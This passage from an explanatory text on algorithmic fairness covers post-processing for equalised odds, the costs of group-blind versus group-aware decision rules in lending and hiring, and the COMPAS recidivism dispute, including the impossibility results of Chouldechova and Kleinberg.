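It may seem that a model designed to have equal error rates should do better than one corrected afterwards. Hardt and colleagues prove that it can't if the score is the best possible one, meaning the true probability of repayment given everything in the applicant's file, including the group. Whatever the mistakes cost, there is then a best rule with equal error rates that uses only this score, the group and perhaps a lottery. (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved a related result for equal false positive rates alone.)

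The proof starts with any rule that decides from an applicant's full file. It replaces each applicant's file with that of a random person who has the same score and belongs to the same group, then applies the rule to the replacement. Given the score and the group, the rest of the file does not help predict repayment. The rule therefore approves the same share of good borrowers and of defaulters in each group as before, and its mistakes cost the same, but its decisions now depend only on the score, the group and chance.

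The best rule can still turn out to be group-blind, as it does in Scenario I.

No real lender has a perfect score, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss from using an approximate one. The bound depends on d, the largest difference, across all groups, outcomes and thresholds, between the share of people who exceed the threshold on the actual score and the share who exceed it on the perfect score. If the loss from each mistake is at most 1, correcting the actual score gives an average loss per person at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best rule with equal error rates. For d = 0.01, this is about 0.028.

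The guarantee is weak for a predictor that is far from the ideal score. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) show that correcting a learned predictor afterwards can be highly suboptimal, and they conclude that the fairness requirement has to be part of the training. For example, the yes-or-no decisions in Scenario I were the most accurate available, but correcting them produced more than twice as many errors as the best rule with equalised odds. However, Woodworth's team also argue that finding the best fair predictor from a sample is computationally intractable, and they propose a looser version of the criterion that a program can learn.

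### Five ways to lend to four racial groups

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003, using data the Federal Reserve had published in a report to Congress. TransRisk is a credit score from the American credit agency TransUnion that runs from 300 to 850. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the next 18 to 24 months. The data cover four racial groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white.

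The study had only the distribution of scores in each group and the share of people at each score who did not default, rather than individual files, but this is all that post-processing needs. A public copy of the data in Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a software toolkit, covers 174,047 people and puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 100. In this copy, 7.9 per cent of Black people have a score of 2 or less, compared with 1.8 per cent of white people. The share of people who did not default also differs slightly between groups at the same score. At a score of 98, for example, it was 98.2 per cent for Black people and 99.0 per cent for white people.

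Many lenders required a score of 620 for loans at their best rates, which corresponded to a non-default rate of 82 per cent. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender who breaks even at that rate. For such a lender, approving a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing a good borrower. (Because one missed debt on any account counts as default, 18 per cent is much higher than the risk on a single new loan, which was about 2 per cent.) They then compared the most profitable version of five rules:

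| Rule | How it sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per race, where 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everybody, where 82% of all people do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per race, with equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per race with a lottery in between, with both rates equal | 80.2% |
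| Equal selection rates | One per race, with equal shares approved | 69.8% |

The race-blind lender gives up less than 1 per cent of the maximum profit. But Black people who would repay are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would, because a larger share of them have low scores. The maximum-profit rule has the same effect. If the lender instead approves the same share of each group, Black people who would repay are the most likely to qualify.

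Under equal opportunity, good borrowers of every race have the same chance of getting a loan, but defaulters do not. This is because the score predicts repayment most accurately for white people. The lender has to approve a larger share of defaulters in a minority group than among white people to approve the same share of good borrowers in both.

Equalised odds removes this advantage by making the lender no more accurate for white people than for the group that is hardest to predict. The lender responds by lending more cautiously, which makes it slightly harder for good borrowers of all races to get a loan. Moving from equal opportunity to equalised odds also costs the lender a further 12.6 per cent of the maximum profit. Anyone who cares mainly about good borrowers has a reason to prefer equal opportunity to equalised odds.

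### Does the lender bear the cost?

Hardt and colleagues see the lost profit as partly an advantage, because it falls on the lender, who can invest in better predictions. Equal opportunity gives the lender some incentive to do so, because the lender loses money on the extra defaulters it approves in a group whose defaults it predicts poorly. The incentive is much stronger under equalised odds, where poor predictions for even a small group can lower the lender's accuracy for everyone.

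Suppose group 1 made up only 1 per cent of applicants to the bank with the yes-or-no program. The best common point would stay the same, so the bank's overall error rate would still rise from about 20 to 26.6 per cent. If the bank then found data that made its predictions for group 1 as good as those for group 0, its error rate would fall back to 20 per cent.

This is a good argument when the lender can improve its predictions. But many lenders buy their scores from a credit agency, and until somebody improves the score, borrowers are harmed along with the lender. In the bank's case, 280 good borrowers in group 0 lose their loans. A lender may also decide to lend less instead of collecting better data. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option, and the incentive to improve predictions can't help then.

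### The objection to the lottery

Small and colleagues object to how the lottery treats individuals. They equalised error rates between Black and white applicants in the same credit data, using the scale from 0 to 100. Under their rule, white applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 both have a 50 per cent chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Black applicants in the lottery have a 97.2 per cent chance, a probability that no white applicant has.

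Their solution is to let the chance of approval rise smoothly between the two thresholds, so that a higher score never lowers someone's chance and a small difference in score can't change it hugely. They tested four such curves on the credit data. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25. The curves equalised error rates about as well as the original lottery, and accuracy for white applicants barely changed, from 82.42 per cent to between 82.43 and 82.44 per cent. Smoothing worked similarly well on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending.

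The smooth version can't be much more accurate, because the worst-predicted group still determines the error rates for everyone. Smoothing removes the sudden jumps but leaves more people's loans to chance, because a smooth curve is equivalent to choosing at random among many thresholds. Mixing only the lowest and highest of these would lose more accuracy than necessary, so the lender could reach the same error rates with a lottery over a narrower range of scores.

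Small and colleagues count two people as similar only if they belong to the same protected group, so the rule can still give a Black and a white applicant with the same score different chances of getting a loan.

Another response is to drop the lottery and accept error rates that are only approximately equal. Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, set one threshold per group by minimising a measure of total error plus a penalty for the squared gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. The user sets the penalty's weight. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also offers a version without randomness, because some uses may require such a version even if it is less accurate or slightly violates the fairness constraint.

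A lender could imitate the lottery without tossing a coin, for example by approving people between the thresholds according to the last digit of their account number, but few applicants would find this fairer. With either method, equalising error rates exactly forces the lender to ignore useful information about the groups it predicts well.

### How many decisions have to change?

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, try to keep the number of randomised decisions small. Their method first finds the best target rates for each group inside the convex hull of its ROC curve. It then takes a base rule that already has group-specific thresholds and, with probability λ, replaces its decision with the toss of a biased coin. To reach the target,

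λ = (target error sum − base error sum) / (1 − base error sum),

where the error sum is the false positive rate plus the false negative rate. In group 0 of the bank example, the error sum has to rise from 0.4 to 0.53125, so λ is 0.21875. The coin there always comes up "refuse", which gives the same correction as before. Several combinations of base rule and coin can reach the same target, and the method picks the one that changes the fewest decisions.

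They required that selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates, and the share of positive decisions that are correct each differ by no more than about five percentage points between groups. They tested the method on COMPAS data and on ACSIncome, a dataset for predicting income from an American census survey.

| | COMPAS | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without fairness constraints | 68% | 79% |
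| Accuracy with all four constraints | 61% | 69% |
| Decisions changed from the base rule | 6% | 3% |

Even a correction tuned on the test data reached only 62 and 69 per cent, so no correction of the same predictor could have done much better. The small number of changed decisions leaves out those that changed because the base rule has different thresholds for different groups. Changing 3 per cent of decisions can lower accuracy by at most three percentage points, so at least seven of the ten points lost on ACSIncome must come from those thresholds.

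Equalising error rates accounts for only a small part of the loss. In the same experiments, a method by Xian and Zhao that aimed only at approximate equalised odds lost about one point of accuracy on each dataset, while reducing the gap in true positive rates from 27 to 9 points on COMPAS and from 24 to 6 points on ACSIncome. A lender who can tolerate small gaps might therefore lose much less than the 20 per cent of profit lost in the credit study, although a small loss of accuracy could still mean a large loss of profit because defaults are expensive.

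### The correction needs to know the group

Each of these corrections requires the lender to know an applicant's group when deciding. Fairlearn, a widely used open-source package, includes a tool based on the method of Hardt and colleagues, and users have to supply the group for every new prediction. In one example in its documentation, a model predicts whether hospital patients will be readmitted, and the tool equalises both error rates across six racial categories. For Asian patients, whom the model predicts best, the tool replaces the model's prediction with a random one 44.5 per cent of the time. It does the same 31.1 per cent of the time for Hispanic patients, 10.7 per cent for African American patients and 7.1 per cent for white patients. The documentation warns that this is "leveling down", which makes predictions worse for one group without making them better for any other.

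Lenders may not be free to use the method. Their algorithms typically exclude race and gender to comply with fair-lending laws, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues note in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*. Jang and colleagues can adapt their method to find a single threshold for everyone, which removes the need for group data at decision time, but they acknowledge that this makes the decisions less fair and less accurate.

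More complicated blind corrections are possible, and *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) discusses post-processing both with and without the group as an input. But a blind rule based only on a credit score would face the same difficulty as the blind rule in Scenario II. Among good borrowers, Black borrowers tend to have lower scores than white borrowers, so the lender would sometimes have to prefer a lower score to a higher one.

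The credit study can't show whether every useful rule with equal error rates has to use race, because it used an existing score. A lender with access to the full files could build a new score from features that predict repayment equally well in every group. It could use race to choose and weight those features during training, and then make each decision without using race.

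## Hiring and admissions: equalising results with a rule that never sees the group

An employer that may use group data to build a rule, but not to apply it, can change the penalties for mistakes during training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* turns equalised odds into a series of ordinary training problems with different penalties. If the current rule refuses too many qualified women, for example, the next round raises the penalty for refusing a qualified woman, and the program fits a new rule. The program needs only the features and the penalties, not anyone's sex. The result is a partly random rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data of any rule that meets the requirement. Other methods penalise a link between sex and the rule's scores, or change some of the past decisions in the data before training.

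The finished rule still has to affect the groups differently to equalise their results, and it can do so only through features other than group membership. Lipton and colleagues studied how this affects individual applicants.

### Hair length as a stand-in for sex

They simulated 2,000 job applicants. The men averaged 11 years of work experience and the women 5, and the women had longer hair. (The paper's formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, which contradicts the text and must be a slip.) The simulated employer had always hired on experience alone. An applicant with 10.2 years had a 50 per cent chance of being hired, and one with 11 years had an 88 per cent chance.

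Lipton and colleagues then trained a rule on 70 per cent of these data, using a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the correlation between sex and the rule's scores. The rule could use experience and hair length, but not sex. Without that limit, the rule was a minimum number of years of experience, but with it, long hair could make up for a lack of experience. On the remaining data, the new rule hired women at 105 per cent of the men's rate, which is close to equal. But it rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and it hired several long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired under the old rule.

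Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that few employers would knowingly measure hair. But they argue that an employer using a blind rule has to guess who the women are, so a woman who resembles the men in the data loses out. An employer that could use sex directly would hire the most experienced women and the most experienced men, regardless of their hair.

### Admissions to a master's programme

The same thing happened with real applications. Lipton and colleagues had data on about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large American university, including whether faculty reviewers had judged each applicant good enough. Men and women had almost the same admission rate, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing 25 per cent of the admitted women's records to rejections. They trained on half the applicants and tested on the other half.

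The remaining features, such as country of origin and research interests, were weak predictors of sex. A model that used them to rank women above men scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guesswork. An ordinary classifier admitted women at 71.4 per cent of the men's rate, and the blind method could raise this to at most 77.6 per cent. It refused 43 people whom the ordinary classifier would have admitted, including 5 women with features more typical of men. Five is a small number, but the method was meant to help women.

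Group-specific thresholds raised the ratio to 78.3 per cent, only slightly more than the blind method did at the same accuracy. Their larger advantage was that they could raise it to almost 100 per cent while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. The employer or university can also add a condition that no woman whom the original rule accepted loses her place.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table shows the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's. The thresholds in the last column have the same accuracy as the blind method.

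| Prediction | Protected attribute | No constraint | Blind method | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Response to marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

Blindness doesn't explain all of these gaps. On two datasets the blind method made selection slightly less equal than no constraint did, because it controls a mathematical stand-in for the difference in selection rates. Another blind method might have done better. However, Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for any selection rates, no blind rule can be more accurate than group-specific thresholds, which choose the people in each group who are most likely to have the positive outcome.

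All of these experiments equalise selection rates, which is demographic parity, not equalised odds. The paper's only formal result about error rates is a corollary that the most accurate rule with equal false positive rates uses group-specific thresholds. Lipton and colleagues say their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity.

Part of the argument also applies to error rates. An employer that knows everyone's group can ignore it, so the best group-aware rule is at least as good as the best blind one under any criterion. But the gap between the two rules can be very different when the aim is to equalise error rates rather than results.

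### A test that works better for one group

Suppose an employer uses a pass-or-fail test that is always right for group 0 but wrong 20 per cent of the time for group 1. The groups are equally large, and half of each is qualified. This example comes from *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026), a paper on comparing sources of information.

An employer that hires everyone who passes will hire half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity without trying. But its error rates are unequal. It hires all of the qualified people and none of the unqualified people in group 0, compared with 80 per cent of the qualified people and 20 per cent of the unqualified people in group 1.

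A group-blind employer that has only the test result faces the same problem as the bank with the yes-or-no program when it ignored group membership. The gap between the groups' true positive rates is 0.2 times the difference between the chance of being hired after passing and the chance after failing, so it disappears only if the employer ignores the test. Equalising the false positive rates requires the same thing, so either equal opportunity or predictive equality alone would make the test useless.

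A second test is wrong 10 per cent of the time for everybody, so it has the same average accuracy as the uneven test. An employer with no fairness requirement would make 10 per cent errors with either. Under equalised odds, an employer who cannot see the group still makes 10 per cent errors with the even test but 50 per cent with the uneven one. In standard theory, adding noise to a source of information can never lead to better decisions. Van Rooyen proves that this remains true for a decision-maker restricted to fair rules, and uses the example to show that two sources with the same ordinary error rate can produce different error rates under that restriction.

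If the employer knows everyone's group, it can equalise the uneven test's error rates by following the test for group 1 and reversing a random 20 per cent of the results for group 0. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent.

### Adding a proxy

The blind employer can get closer to this if it has a proxy. Suppose the employer also sees a feature, such as hair length, that matches an applicant's group with probability q. Given the group, the feature provides no information about qualifications or the test result. Here, an applicant "looks like" the group that the proxy suggests.

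If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best blind rule follows the test for everyone who looks like group 1. Among people who look like group 0, it hires those who pass with probability a and those who fail with probability 1 − a. The true positive rates are

group 0: qa + (1 − q),

group 1: 0.6(1 − q)a + 0.6q + 0.2.

Setting them equal gives

a = (1.6q − 0.8) / (1.6q − 0.6),

true positive rate = (1.4q − 0.6) / (1.6q − 0.6).

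The false positive rate is one minus the true positive rate, and it also matches across groups.

| Proxy matches the group, q | True positive rate | False positive rate | Chance of a job after passing, if the applicant looks like group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% (a coin toss for everyone) |
| 0.6 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| 0.7 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 61.5% |
| 0.9 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 76.2% |
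| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

With a perfect proxy, the blind rule makes the same decisions as the group-aware one. With a weak proxy, where q is below 0.625, it perversely gives people who look like group 0 a better chance of a job if they fail the test than if they pass it. At q = 0.6, their chances are 55.6 per cent if they fail and 44.4 per cent if they pass.

At q = 0.9 the blind rule costs only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with the group-aware rule. Its effect on individuals is much larger. Every qualified applicant has an 80 per cent chance of a job under the group-aware rule, but under the blind rule the chance depends on appearance:

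| Qualified applicant | Looks like group 0 | Looks like group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Member of group 0 | 76.2% | 100% |
| Member of group 1 | 65.7% | 80% |

The two rows have the same average, 78.6 per cent, because most people look like their own group. Members of group 1 who look like group 0 do worst. The test is unreliable for them, and the correction intended for group 0 reduces their chances further. This doesn't show up under equalised odds, which compares only group averages.

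### How the best blind rule works

Hair length and the proxy are examples of a general pattern. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out the best rule for a decision-maker who weighs accuracy against equal selection rates. Let η(x) be the chance that someone with features x has the positive outcome, and let γ(x) be the chance that they belong to group 1. The best rule accepts them if

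η(x) > c + λ(γ(x) − k).

Here c is the cut-off without a fairness requirement, λ sets the strength and direction of the correction, and k is a constant. If the group is one of the features, γ(x) is always 0 or 1, and the formula produces two fixed cut-offs. Otherwise the cut-off varies with the predicted probability of group membership.

Suppose group 1 is men, c and k are both 0.5, and λ is 0.2. A group-aware employer would require a 60 per cent chance of success from men and 40 per cent from women. A blind employer would require 58 per cent from any applicant, man or woman, whose file looks 90 per cent likely to be a man's, and 42 per cent from any applicant whose file looks 10 per cent likely to be a man's.

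For equal opportunity, the rule accepts someone if

η(x) × [1 − (λ/π)(γ₁(x) − k)] > c,

where π is the overall base rate and γ₁(x) is the chance that a person with features x belongs to group 1, given that their outcome is positive. This last condition matters in the example with the uneven test. A test result reveals nothing about an applicant's group on its own, because half of each group passes. But a qualified applicant who fails must belong to group 1, since the test is always right for group 0. The test is therefore neutral between the groups for selection rates but not for error rates.

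Zeng and colleagues give a similar formula for equal false positive rates, in which the cut-off depends on how strongly a person's features suggest someone with a negative outcome from one group rather than the other. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that cut-offs also vary from person to person when there are several protected attributes, and that a program can learn such a rule if it weights mistakes differently for different people.

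Equalised odds imposes two requirements at once. Zeng and colleagues' theorem on it covers only group-aware rules, but Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, also cover blind ones. Their rule needs four predictions for each applicant: the chances of being a qualified member of group 0 (Q₀), an unqualified member of group 0 (U₀), a qualified member of group 1 (Q₁) and an unqualified member of group 1 (U₁). It combines these using fixed weights. In the example with the proxy, it hires anyone for whom

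(1 − t)(Q₀ − U₀) + (1 + t)(Q₁ − U₁)

is above zero, and draws lots if the total is exactly zero. With t = 0, this would mean hiring everyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. Equalising the error rates at q = 0.9 requires t = 8/7.

Someone who passes the test and looks like group 0 has a 90 per cent chance of being in Q₀, an 8 per cent chance of being in Q₁ and a 2 per cent chance of being in U₁, which makes the total zero. This person is 98 per cent likely to be qualified but still has to enter the lottery. Someone who passes and looks like group 1 is only 82 per cent likely to be qualified and always gets the job. The group-aware employer produces the same reversal, so blindness isn't the cause. It turns away a fifth of the people in group 0 who pass, though all of them are qualified, and hires everyone in group 1 who passes, though only 80 per cent of them are.

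### How much does blindness cost?

Menon and Williamson show that a fairness requirement reduces a decision-maker's accuracy only slightly if different features predict the outcome and the group, and more if the same features predict both. The first steps towards equality may not reduce accuracy at all, but each further step reduces it by at least as much as the one before.

In the proxy example, a feature that reveals the group can reduce the loss from equalising error rates, because the employer needs it to correct an uneven test. A weaker proxy requires a larger correction, with t rising from 1 for a perfect proxy to 1.14 at q = 0.9, 1.69 at q = 0.7 and 2.33 at q = 0.6.

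*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* contains a related result for equal opportunity. If the decision-maker knows the group, the correction stays below a fixed limit however small the allowed gap in true positive rates. If the group is unknown, the correction in some populations grows in inverse proportion to the allowed gap. A large correction magnifies every error in predicting the group, so learning a good blind rule takes more data. The paper compares each learned rule with the best possible rule of the same kind, blind or aware. Its "cost of group-blindness" is therefore the added difficulty of learning a blind rule, on top of any difference between the best blind rule and the best aware one.

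The same paper measured how hard it can be to learn a blind rule. One simulation used 1,000 examples to train the program and another 1,000 to adjust the rule. With an allowed gap of 8 percentage points, the best possible blind rule had an error rate of 26.3 per cent and the learned one 31.2 per cent. With an allowed gap of 20 points, the rates were 21.7 and 25.3 per cent. At the 8-point limit, the method of Zeng and colleagues had a lower error rate than the learned rule, 27.2 per cent, but its gap averaged 9.7 points and exceeded 20 in about one run in twenty. So an employer with a few thousand past cases may lose accuracy by using a blind rule, or may wrongly believe it has equalised the true positive rates.

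There is less evidence from real data. The five datasets in the earlier table concern selection rates, and the blind method used there had its own faults. Menon and Williamson tested their formula on German credit data, with people over and under 25 as the two groups. They estimated the two probabilities separately and combined them, which gave lower error at strict fairness levels than a method by Zafar's team. Their experiment also equalised selection rates, but it suggests that some of the disadvantage Lipton and colleagues found comes from the choice of blind method.

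### When group labels are missing or wrong

Every method so far needs group labels for the training data. Zeng and colleagues regard having no labels at all as a very different problem, which may require inferring people's groups. That inference is risky if it relies on the same features as the decision.

Suppose the employer with the uneven test has no record of anyone's group and uses appearance instead, with q = 0.9. It hires everyone who passes and looks like group 1. Among people who look like group 0, it hires five-sixths of those who pass and one-sixth of those who fail. If the employer audits the results by appearance, it finds a true positive rate of 82 per cent for both apparent groups and concludes that the gap is gone. But the real rates are 85 per cent in group 0 and 79 per cent in group 1, so the correction has only reduced the gap from 20 points to 6.

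Random errors in the records do less damage. Suppose the employer has the wrong group label for a random 10 per cent of applicants, regardless of their qualifications, test results or appearance. Each recorded group is then a mixture of the two real ones, and the recorded gap is 80 per cent of the real gap. If the recorded gap is zero, so is the real one, so the employer can still find the right blind rule, although it will need more data. If it tolerates a small gap, it has to allow for the difference, because a recorded gap of 5 points means a real gap of 6.25.

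Xian and Zhao give a more general condition. If the group predictor is multicalibrated, their method keeps its fairness guarantee even when its other predictions are poor. Multicalibration roughly means that the predictor's probabilities are right on average within many overlapping sets of people as well as overall. For example, among engineers given a 70 per cent probability of being a woman, about 70 per cent should be women, and the same should hold among recent graduates. Checking this also requires some reliable group labels.

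*Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2021) deliberately adds noise to Menon and Williamson's method, so that training can use group labels without the finished model leaking anyone's group. The modified method satisfies differential privacy, a guarantee that the result reveals very little about any one person's data. It outperformed an earlier private method in three of four experiments. The paper also proves that the original method, without the privacy protection, approaches the best group-blind rule for equal opportunity as the training data grow.

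### A safeguard or a disguise?

Part of the case for a group-blind rule is that outsiders can easily check that it is blind, and a manager can't quietly raise the bar for one group by changing a setting, because the rule has no input for group. The employer also doesn't have to ask every applicant about their race or sex and attach the answer to the decision.

Lipton and colleagues think much of this protection is illusory. A blind rule can do anything a group-aware rule can if other features are perfect proxies for the group, and with partial proxies it still favours one group but distributes the benefit badly. The researchers also object that the settings of a training method are hard to interpret, whereas policymakers can debate whether two thresholds are too far apart.

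They also point to a bad incentive. An employer that must equalise results with a group-blind rule has a reason to collect features that predict the group but have nothing to do with the job. A policy meant to keep sex out of hiring could, for example, give employers a reason to record hair length. In the example with the uneven test, adding an irrelevant proxy with q = 0.9 raises the true positive rate from 50 to 78.6 per cent.

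I find this objection convincing for rules like the one in the hair-length simulation. The program gave hair length no weight until it had to equalise hiring rates, so hair length served only as a proxy for sex. The objection is much weaker against a feature that would carry the same weight without any fairness requirement. It fails entirely in cases like Scenario I, where the best rule with equal error rates uses only the financial record and gains nothing from guessing the group. This doesn't settle whether the law treats a deliberate proxy differently from the group itself.

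Group-specific thresholds can also do more harm when used to equalise error rates than when used to equalise selection rates. With the uneven test, even the group-aware employer has to turn away qualified members of group 0 whom it could identify perfectly, whereas a university in the admissions experiment can promise that no woman will lose a place because of the correction.

An employer can avoid both problems by using group data to choose the test rather than to correct the decisions. With the test that is wrong 10 per cent of the time for everyone, a blind rule has error rates of 10 per cent in both groups. That is half the rate the group-aware employer gets with the uneven test, even though the two tests are equally accurate on average.

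## Pretrial detention in Broward County: a race-blind score with unequal error rates, and the cost of equalising them

In Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, left out race and predicted about equally well for black and white people, but its error rates for the two groups were very different.

Most people booked into the county's jail answered a questionnaire, and the COMPAS software then scored them from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing a new crime. Northpointe, which made the software, called scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores drew on more than 100 factors, such as age and criminal history, but not on race. The county used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

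### The dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, argued that the score was biased against black people. It contrasted an 18-year-old black woman, who scored 8 after taking a child's bicycle and scooter, with a 41-year-old white man, who scored 3 after shoplifting tools and had already served five years for armed robbery. Two years later she had no new charges, while he was in prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

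The figures come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The positive outcome is reoffending, defined as a new arrest within two years, and the positive decision is a medium or high score. A false positive is therefore someone who scored medium or high but was not arrested again within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
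| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Reoffended, of those with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |
| Reoffended, of those with a low score | 532 of 1,522 = 35.0% | 461 of 1,600 = 28.8% |

ProPublica counted medium and high scores as positive, which some critics thought set the bar too low. Even when it counted only high scores, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. Its data also overcounted reoffenders. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent, but finds that the correction makes little difference to the two error rates.

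Northpointe, now called Equivant, rejected the charge of bias, objecting in its *Response to ProPublica* that the statistics ignore the different base rates of black and white defendants. The company preferred to compare people with the same label, as in the last two rows of the table. On that comparison the races look much more alike, and more alike still at some individual scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues report, for example, that 61 per cent of black defendants and 60 per cent of white defendants who scored 7 reoffended. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups, putting two defendants in the right order 62.3 per cent of the time if they were black and 62.5 per cent if they were white.

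Because COMPAS does not use race, race can affect the score only through other features. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. The remaining gap must come from other inputs or from the way the software combines these four.

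### Both sides' figures follow from the base rates

ProPublica and Northpointe both reported real features of the same table. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive decisions that are correct, is 63.0 per cent for black defendants and 59.1 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova showed that two groups with the same PPV but different base rates cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

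Let p be the base rate in a group of N people and FNR the false negative rate. The score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) reoffenders. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose the score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If half of the first group reoffend, the score flags 350 reoffenders and 233 others, so the false positive rate is 233 out of 500, or 46.7 per cent. If 40 per cent of the second group reoffend, it flags 280 reoffenders and 187 others, so the false positive rate is 187 out of 600, or 31.1 per cent.

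A court could insist on equal PPVs and equal false positive rates if it let the false negative rates differ, but in Broward the score would then have to miss more than two-thirds of the black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova thinks it may be better to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a separate cut-off for each race. If black defendants had the same two error rates as white defendants, a medium or high score would be a stronger sign of risk for a black defendant, because 70 per cent of the black defendants flagged would reoffend, compared with 59 per cent of the white defendants flagged.

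How much the gap matters depends on what courts do with the score. If a medium or high score always added 100 days in jail, black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend 45 extra days there on average, and their white counterparts 23. (ProPublica measured the errors in the labels. Judges still made the decisions, and nobody went to jail automatically for scoring 5.)

### The same conflict for scores

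Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups, so that of the people in either group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30 per cent have the positive outcome.
- People with the positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
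- People with the negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions extend equal false negative and false positive rates to scores. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The reason takes only a line of algebra. Let x be the average score of people with the positive outcome and y the average score of everyone else, and suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the positive outcome, so px + (1 − p)y = p. This rearranges to

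p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. The exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where the division is impossible and the score is a perfect predictor.

If the base rates are equal, giving everyone that base rate as a score meets all three conditions, but the score can't tell people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

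Their theorem covers both group-aware and group-blind scores, because it allows the features to reveal a person's group. COMPAS could not have met all three conditions in Broward, whether race was added or every proxy for it removed.

The theorem has weaker implications for yes-or-no decisions. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) attributes a common confusion to testing the score for calibration but the decisions made from it for equal error rates. A lender can have both a calibrated score and decisions with equal error rates, as in Scenario II, which uses two cut-offs on wealth. The PPVs then differ widely, with 97.5 per cent of approved borrowers repaying in the richer group and 41.8 per cent in the poorer group.

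### The best rule with equal false positive rates

Many rules have equal false positive rates, and some are much better than others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out which is best for a court that counts each violent crime prevented as a gain of 1 and each person detained as a loss of c, where c is between 0 and 1. Detaining someone whose risk of violent crime is r is then worth r − c on average.

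With no fairness requirement, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their race. If the court requires equal false positive rates, the best rule sets a separate risk cut-off for each group.

Their proof shows that any rule with equal false positive rates can be improved if it isn't a set of cut-offs. In some group, such a rule detains people at low risk while releasing others at higher risk. Suppose it detains 10 people with a 10 per cent risk and releases 15 people with a 40 per cent risk. On average, nine of the 10 and nine of the 15 would commit no violence. The court can therefore release the 10 and detain the 15 without changing the false positive rate, and it prevents six violent crimes instead of one. It detains five more people but also prevents five more crimes, and preventing one crime outweighs the burden of detaining one person.

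The theorem assumes that risk varies smoothly from 0 to 1, with no large clusters of people at the same risk, so that the court can always find cut-offs that match the rates exactly. It covers only the false positive rate. Equalising the false negative rate as well would usually require a lottery, as it did with credit scores.

### What equalising would have cost

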